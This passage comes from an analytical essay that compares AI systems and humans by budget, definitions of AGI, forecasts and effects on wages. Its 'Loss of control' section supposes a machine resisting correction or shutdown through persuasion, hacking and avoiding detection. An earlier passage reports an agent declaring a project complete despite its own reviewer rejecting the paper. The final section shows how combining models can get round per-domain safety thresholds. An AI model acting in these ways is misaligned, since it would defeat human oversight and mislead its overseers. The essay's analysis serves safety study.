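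The repeated attempts also give a rough idea of how Astra's chance of success grows with its budget. It settled problem 74, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts, and problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, in all four. The cost of each solution shows how many of these attempts would have finished within a lower limit:

| Limit per attempt | Problem 74 solved | Problem 126 solved |
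|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The numbers are small, and Astra might have paced itself differently under a lower limit, but a single attempt at $200 could easily have made the same model look able or unable to solve either problem. More money didn't help with most of the set. Adamczewski and Bloom completed at least two attempts at each of 56 other conjectures, 172 in total, and none succeeded.

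These results don't allow a fair comparison with people, because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve. A mathematician with $300 of paid time would probably settle none of the 68. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The solvers weren't limited to $300, so their solutions don't show what Astra or any other model could do for that amount.

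### The price of a finished task

A cheap attempt isn't a bargain if it usually fails. Suppose an attempt costs c, checking its result costs v, and a fraction s of attempts succeed. If we keep trying until one succeeds, and each attempt has the same independent chance, the expected cost of a finished task is

(c + v)/s.

For the Erdős problems, c is $300, s is about 3% and v is close to zero because a computer checks the proof. This gives an average of roughly $10,000 per solved problem over the whole set, but $10,000 may not be enough to solve a particular problem.

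Checking is more expensive in most other work. In *Buildrix*, 79% of the agents' runs succeeded, so a task that costs $1.22 per run would cost about $1.54 to finish if checking were free. If an engineer spent half an hour on each check, at $60 an hour, it would cost about $40. The agent can't reliably do the checking itself. In Cole and colleagues' experiment, models overestimated how well their work would do on hidden test cases by 21 points on average.

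*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) shows the same difficulty. Human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents based on two older models cost $0.94 and $2.39. The agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both humans and agents completed. This excludes every task that only the humans could finish, for which the agents' cost per completed task would be infinite.

Comparisons at equal cost go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If wages stay the same, a machine that costs ten times as much as a person for the same work could become cheaper within a year or two, without getting any better at the work.

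### Energy and upbringing

The human brain does much better when measured by energy than by time or money. It runs on about 20 watts, or 0.02 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per hour. The whole body uses about 100 watts, and which figure to count is debatable, since a brain can't work without a body.

Whether a machine or a person uses less energy depends heavily on the task. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A human brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and the whole body in about 9. The machine therefore uses less energy on a request that would take a person ten minutes.

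Long tasks are different, although AI companies rarely publish how much energy they take. We can estimate an upper limit from the price. Astra's solution to problem 74 in the main test cost $218 and took 15 hours. If electricity costs 10 cents per kWh and OpenAI charges at least enough to cover it, the solution used at most 2,180 kWh, enough to run a brain for about 12 years. If electricity makes up 5% of the price, the solution used 109 kWh, enough for about seven months. A mathematician's brain would have used 0.3 kWh in the same 15 hours. So people probably use much less energy per hour of work, but a mathematician who needed a year to solve the problem could still use more energy than Astra did.

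These figures leave out the energy needed to produce a trained mind. A brain uses about 3,500 kWh in its first 20 years. Meta reported that training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 31 million chip-hours. At the chips' maximum power of 700 watts, this comes to about 22 million kWh, or about as much as 6,000 brains use in 20 years. But Meta had to train the model only once for any number of copies, while each person's brain has to develop separately. If the copies do the work of more than about 6,000 people, training them takes less energy per worker than growing the brains would.

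The choice of resource depends on the purpose of the comparison. Time matters most in an emergency, money matters to an employer, and energy matters to anyone designing a robot that carries its own battery. Which mind is better can depend on the resource, so anyone who claims that one mind is better at equal budgets has to specify which resource is equal.

### Better equipped or more intelligent?

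Some people object that a mind which wins because it has more resources is only better equipped. A person with a crane can lift more than a weightlifter, but we don't call that person stronger. Similarly, a machine that beats a human by using a thousand times as much energy may not be more intelligent.

The AI researcher François Chollet made this view precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill, or how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, or how efficiently it acquires new skills. He measures this efficiency relative to the system's experience and its *priors*, the knowledge built into it from the start. If two systems start with the same priors and reach the same skill at equally unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

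People do well against language models when compared by how much data they learn from. A child has heard fewer than about 100 million words by age 13, while Llama 3.1 learned from about 15 trillion tokens. But the comparison is uncertain because people also learn from sight, touch and movement, and because evolution may have given them priors that a language model has to learn from text.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle tests based on Chollet's ideas, publishes the cost per task next to each score. In December 2024, it reported that OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of one set of puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. The model was the same both times, so it would be odd to say that it had become more intelligent when it had only been given more computing resources.

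In the example, the objection applies to Finn but not to Gil. Finn beats Eve only because he has 16 hours and she has one, so he is better equipped but not a better programmer. Gil would beat Eve by 30 points if they both had 16 hours. His ability to use a large budget well is part of what makes him a good programmer.

AI agents also differ in this ability. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes experiments in which two agents finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper. A larger budget wouldn't necessarily improve such an agent's work.

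Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, reject the distinction between a mind and its equipment. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, language and other agents. In their example, a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a bulb socket is disposed to light a bulb, but no single part or pair of parts has this disposition. They argue that an agent on its own likewise lacks the disposition to succeed at a task, because its performance generally won't carry over to a different context.

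The experiment with Opus 5.5's time limit supports Barack and Jaegle on this point, since changing one stated number changed its performance. But they also conclude that intelligence is incommensurable among agents, meaning that no common scale can measure it. I don't think this follows if it is meant to rule out every comparison. We can put two batteries into the same circuit and see which gives a brighter light. Jaffe and Sherburn did something similar when they gave every human and model the same AI programmer. This still compares the people and models in that context, though the result might change with a different programmer.

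The objection about equipment matters less if we want to know what a mind will do. A new drug helps a patient equally whether its inventor was brilliant or had a lot of computing power, and a chess player who loses to a machine has lost however much computing power the machine used. For questions like these, the relevant budget is the one each mind actually has.

That budget is less stable than a mind's efficiency. An owner can quickly cut or double a machine's computing power, and people can use machines to extend their own budgets. But some equipment can't be bought or sold. Someone who receives $220,000 can hire other people or pay for AI, but can't buy a second brain to think with or make their own run ten times as fast. The same money can often pay for a machine to think for longer or run more copies of itself.

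## What counts as superhuman AI, and which arguments need it to dominate

People who predict or fear superhuman AI use definitions that differ in whom the machine has to beat, at how many tasks and with what resources.

The statistician I. J. Good (1966, usually dated to 1965) gave the strictest definition. His "ultraintelligent machine" can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This requires more than dominance, which allows ties. A machine that far outdid everyone at science but only equalled the best poets at poetry would not qualify.

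Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* is slightly weaker. It requires AI to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", which is near-dominance with a few exceptions. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, similarly defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". One reader objected that the group hadn't specified what "virtually" means. The same objection applies to METR, which tests AI systems and uses "AGI" for AI that automates "the vast majority" of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. With 1,000 tasks, these phrases could allow ten exceptions or a hundred.

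### One person, the best person or everyone together

Suppose the best mathematician scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in law, and the best lawyer scores 35 in mathematics and 95 in law. A machine that scores 90 in both would dominate most people but neither of these two, while one that scores 96 in both would dominate everyone. Good's definition requires the second kind of machine, because surpassing every person at every task means surpassing the best person at each.

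In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) starts with a different standard, calling a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Both definitions assume that one number can measure intelligence, though he later drops this assumption. If that number is an average, the machine that scores 90 in both subjects could be AI+ even though a specialist beats it in each.

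Neither machine necessarily beats the mathematician and the lawyer working together. On a patent case that involves difficult mathematics, each can handle the part the other can't, and they can check each other's work. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make this harder comparison when they write of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". A single copy of a program could be better than the best person at every task and still lose to eight billion people, while a million copies might win. The number of copies is part of the machine's budget, so a claim that it surpasses humanity as a whole has to state that number.

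### AGI as a profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of psychological testing. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
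|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on this task set, tying it on three tasks and beating it on the rest. But GPT-5 fell well short of AGI because it couldn't form lasting memories and did poorly on several other abilities.

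Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories still gets 9 points for the pair, although he doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. This is a fair objection to the totals of 27 and 57, but it doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because reaching 100 requires full marks on every ability, whatever positive weights the abilities have.

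*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a family of averages that penalise weak spots. If the ten scores, as fractions of the maximum, are x₁ to x₁₀, the generalised mean with exponent p is

((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the plain average, which is 57% for GPT-5. With p = 0.5, GPT-5 gets 49% and GPT-4 gets 15%. As p approaches zero, a single score of zero brings the whole result to zero. Both models score zero on storing long-term memories, so they tie even though GPT-5 dominates GPT-4. Penalising weak spots this heavily hides differences such as GPT-5's six-point lead in mathematics.

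The maximum scores also don't show how far ahead a machine is. A program that proves new theorems gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that knows school algebra and calculus well. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this, since they want to identify "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They don't claim that a score of 100 predicts which jobs a system can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't state whether a system may wait for instructions or has to act on its own initiative.

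A framework by Morris and colleagues, which Krakauer describes, rates a system's depth (how well it does particular tasks) separately from its breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). Under this framework, a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow.

### How the definition moves the date

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, when AGI would arrive. To qualify, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

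- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

No human comes close to this standard, since nobody is in the top tenth of every occupation. The 10% allowance applies within each occupation, so a system that can do 99% of the tasks in most jobs but only 85% in one does not meet it.

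The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates leave out the chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including the experts' 20% chance of that, their figures don't give even odds until the late 2050s.

The same panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median dates were 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The panel's forecasts differed by about 20 years depending on whether AI had to do well at one kind of work or at nearly all kinds.

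Even the narrow forecasts may underestimate progress. The experts expected the longest such task by the end of 2026 to take 3.4 hours. During the survey, with more than seven months of the year left, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Stricter definitions of "superhuman AI" lead to later dates even when everyone agrees about the speed of progress, as a simple model shows. Suppose a machine's lead over people across 100 unrelated tasks follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and its average lead grows by s every four years. Once it wins half the tasks, the machine takes about 6.6 years to win 95% of them and 9.8 years to have an even chance of winning all 100. If machines overtake people gradually, task by task, as Felten expects, the arrival of superhuman AI could reasonably be dated to any year in that decade.

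Small changes in wording can also change the standard. A footnote to the survey describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This requires more skill than the 90th percentile, but not success in every occupation. Neither version is stricter overall, so we can't tell from the wording alone which should be reached first.

Some definitions go further and require machines to replace all human workers. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of automating all human jobs by 2116. Individual forecasters also change their definitions, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, so a forecast can change even if the forecaster's opinion of the technology hasn't.

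### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system if they can no longer correct it or shut it down. A machine that is better than people at everything might still do as they ask, so dominance alone isn't enough to cause a loss of control. Good called his machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Dominance isn't necessary either. If a machine resists people, the outcome depends on particular abilities, such as planning, persuasion, breaking into computers, making money and avoiding detection. People could remain better at writing poetry or recognising faces without gaining power over the machine, just as squirrels gain no power over people by remembering where they buried acorns.

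Whether one human advantage would stop a machine depends on whether the machine needs that ability. Suppose its plan has four steps that must all succeed, and its chances are 90% on three but 5% on the fourth, where people are much better. Its overall chance is then under 4%. If it instead has four independent plans with a 30% chance each, at least one succeeds 76% of the time, and blocking any one of them helps people much less.

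Physical work is a plausible fourth step. Computers need power stations, chip factories and repairs, which people currently provide. That gives a machine a strong reason not to harm the people it depends on, but a human advantage only protects people if the machine can't buy it, steal it or do without it. A machine could hire people for this work, since someone who maintains a power station doesn't usually ask who is using the electricity.

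In such a conflict, a machine would face governments, companies and other AI systems, with all the resources they have. Being better than every individual at planning and persuasion may not be enough against a million people who already control the armies and data centres. The argument for loss of control therefore needs a machine, or a group of machines, to be ahead of this whole opposition in enough abilities to carry out at least one workable plan. This involves fewer tasks than dominance does, but it may require beating a stronger opponent.

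Causing temporary harm requires far less capability. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England, although it could do little besides copy itself and lock files.

### An intelligence explosion

Good also argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Those could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This argument only requires the machine to surpass people at designing machines, so it would also apply to a machine that was bad at poetry.

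Chalmers makes this explicit in the version that Bensinger prefers. It needs two capacities. G is one that helps a system build successors with more of the same capacity, such as programming ability. H is one that people care about, such as the ability to do science. Write G(x) for the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) for the largest amount of G in any system that x can build. The premises are:

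1. People can build a system with more G than they have. From then on, a system with a given factor more G than another can also build successors with at least that factor more G.
2. Any level of H comes with a high enough level of G.

Let δ be the ratio between the first machine's G and ours. The first premise implies that the first machine can build a second with at least δ times its own G, which can build a third, and so on. After n generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If each generation is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. The second premise implies that H also eventually reaches any level. The conclusion holds only if nothing stops the systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build successors.

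This replaces the single scale of intelligence with a total order on one capacity, which is much easier to defend. The machine doesn't have to start out better than people at anything else. Chalmers adds that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level overall, if that system could improve itself.

The first premise is the weaker one. If a 10% improvement leads to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the improvements continue forever but total only about 21%. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious threat to the premise, although he thinks even a limited improvement would have large effects if the machines were also much faster.

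AI research is also several tasks. A researcher writes code, chooses experiments, interprets results and waits for computers to finish. If people still have to do a fraction h of the work at the old speed and machines do the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

With h = 0.1, this is less than 10 however fast the machines are. So within AI research, one remaining human advantage can greatly slow the process, and a rapid explosion needs near-dominance over that small set of tasks. Opus 5.5's average lead over human experts in designing experiments, described earlier, is evidence about one part of that set.

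Tradeoffs matter more for the second premise, because G could explode without H if the two competed for resources. Chalmers answers that the designer doesn't need H if it can build something that has H. The programmers who built IBM's Deep Blue could not have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, but their machine did. A brilliant programmer that knows little biology could also build a separate system that is good at biology. The tradeoff would then limit each system, but not what they can do together.

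Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People may decide not to build such systems, or the systems may decide not to build successors. We cannot predict either decision from any ordering of capabilities.

### Why a dominated worker can still earn a wage

A machine can take over a job without being better than the worker if it does the work well enough at a lower cost. Whether the worker can find something else to do is a separate question, and even dominance affects that surprisingly little.

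Suppose a data centre has 100 chip-hours a day. One chip-hour produces 12 market analyses or 4 translations. Ruth, a human worker, produces 1 analysis or 2 translations in an hour, so the machine dominates her on these tasks. Customers want 200 translations a day and as many analyses as they can get.

| Who does what | Translations | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre does everything | 200 | 600 |
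| Ruth spends 8 hours on analyses | 200 | 608 |
| Ruth spends 8 hours on translations | 200 | 648 |

Ruth's 16 translations free 4 chip-hours, which the machine can use to produce 48 more analyses. Economists say that she has a *comparative advantage* in translation, because she gives up half an analysis for each translation, while the machine gives up three. Her work is valuable because the machine's chip-hours are limited. If they were unlimited, the machine could produce the extra analyses without her.

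In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the same idea by comparing people and ants. Even a vastly superior mind may gain from trading with a weaker one, as long as the stronger mind has other uses for its time.

Each hour of Ruth's work saves half a chip-hour, which limits what anyone will pay for it. If a chip-hour costs $40, she can earn up to $20 an hour. If it costs $4, she can earn up to $2. In general, let p be the price of a chip-hour and α the number of chip-hours needed to replace an hour of her work. Her wage is then at most pα, and it falls below what she needs to live on, say $5 an hour, once

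pα < 5.

Here that happens when chip-hours cost less than $10. Better software has the same effect. If a chip-hour produced 16 translations instead of 4, an hour of Ruth's work would save only an eighth of a chip-hour, so even at $40 per chip-hour she would earn at most $5. She has a comparative advantage in translation in all these cases, but that only determines which job she should choose.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has the same limit in its model. In the model's transition to AI, the wage of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of AI. Once AI becomes the cheaper option, those workers all move into producing AI. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which still have some work in entertainment but are far fewer than before the car. The principle of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above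 any particular level.

### When wages fall below subsistence

Ruth's wage of $2 may be less alarming than it looks, because $2 will buy more if cheap chips also make everything she buys cheaper. Her hour is worth six analyses whether a chip-hour costs $40 or $4. The danger comes from things that computation alone can't make cheap, such as food.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the more hopeful case. In his model, AGI can do all work if it has enough computation, and computation is limited at any moment but grows without end. If all kinds of work are essential for growth, output eventually becomes

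Y = A(Q + Σ c(s)H(s)),

where Q is the total amount of computation, H(s) is the number of workers with skill s, c(s) is the computation needed to replace one of them, and A is the output from one unit of computation. A worker's wage is A·c(s), the value of the computation saved.

Workers do whichever of their possible tasks is hardest to automate, so c(s) depends on that task. A single human advantage is therefore worth more here than in a conflict, where an opponent may be able to avoid it. But if too many people crowd into the same inessential work, their wages fall below the limit set by c(s). Restrepo thinks some of this work, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment, may never be worth automating because its wages are so low.

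He also proves that wages as a whole don't fall below their level before AGI if computation and human skill are the only scarce resources. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as before, they could still produce what they used to earn. In a competitive economy, moving them can't raise total output, so they must already be producing at least that much outside the zone. Individual groups can still lose, especially if software improves suddenly and takes over the last task they had to themselves.

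The share of income that goes to workers still falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers, so the computers equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If AGI arrived today and needed as much computation as a brain, human labour would still far exceed what computers could supply. In the long run he allows for up to 10^54 operations per second. At that limit, eight billion brains would account for less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

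*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption. Tasks people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room and picking things up, often take far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as algebra. If some essential physical work needs too much computation to automate, people keep doing it and keep a positive share of income. If computation grows without limit and automating such work takes a finite amount of it, this only delays the outcome.

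The proof about total wages also fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone without AGI would have to compete with the machines for it. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his case on this. Suppose output is

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is now the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c. AGI that can replace people in every job counts as extra labour.

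Take a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and suppose that wages start at 20 times subsistence. If labour doubles and nothing else changes, wages fall by 24%, so 11 doublings push them below subsistence. If capital doubles along with labour, only land stays fixed, and wages fall by 7% each time. Wages then drop below subsistence after 44 doublings, when there is about 18 trillion times as much labour. An improvement in technology of just over 7% per doubling would prevent this fall.

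With these numbers, a shortage of factories threatens wages much sooner than a shortage of land. The formula may understate the problem with land, since it assumes that other inputs can replace land fairly easily, but people need food, and factories can't replace that. Barnett imagines AGIs bidding up the price of land to run computers on it until nobody living on a wage can afford to grow food. He expects technology to keep wages up for a while, perhaps many years, but not forever, because productivity has physical limits. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

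Barnett stresses that low wages wouldn't have to mean starvation. People could live on dividends if they owned enough of the economy, or on welfare payments or charity if its owners shared their wealth.

Wages would therefore collapse only if machines could cheaply replace workers at nearly everything those workers could do, and something workers need were in short supply. The machines wouldn't have to do the work better. In Barnett's scenario, a machine that is slightly worse than people at every task but costs a hundredth as much would have much the same effect as one that dominates them.

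### Thresholds for single domains

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. A model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards regardless of its other abilities, so companies don't require dominance before they restrict it.

In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. The 2025 version of the framework defines this level partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month and judged that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, but not the next one, which concerns novel weapons.

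These judgements require only a total order within each domain, so nobody has to decide how much skill at hacking is worth compared with skill at biology, or whether Astra is smarter than a person. A threshold is also useful early, because a model can be dangerous in one domain while people are still better in most others. An average of all its abilities could hide this danger, just as it can hide a lack of long-term memory.

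Dominance does let a developer clear some models without further argument. If one model stays below every threshold, so does any model it dominates on the same tests. A new model that is incomparable with the first needs its own assessment, because it does better on at least one test.

The weakness of separate thresholds is that abilities combine. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets both the biology and the planning right, with independent chances of success, and the threshold for each is 0.7:

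| Model | Biology | Planning | Chance that both succeed | Reaches a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | Yes, in biology |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | No |

Y is more than four times as likely as X to succeed, but only X triggers stronger safeguards. Lower thresholds would catch Y but would also restrict many harmless models. Developers can instead test whether a model completes a whole attack in a safe simulation, which measures its combined abilities directly. But they have to think of the right combinations to test, and ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

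Users can also combine models. Someone with access to X and to a second model that scores 0.1 in biology and 0.65 in planning can use X for the biology and the second model for the planning, which gives a 52% chance of success. The second model does not reach any of the thresholds, and on its own it succeeds less than 7% of the time.
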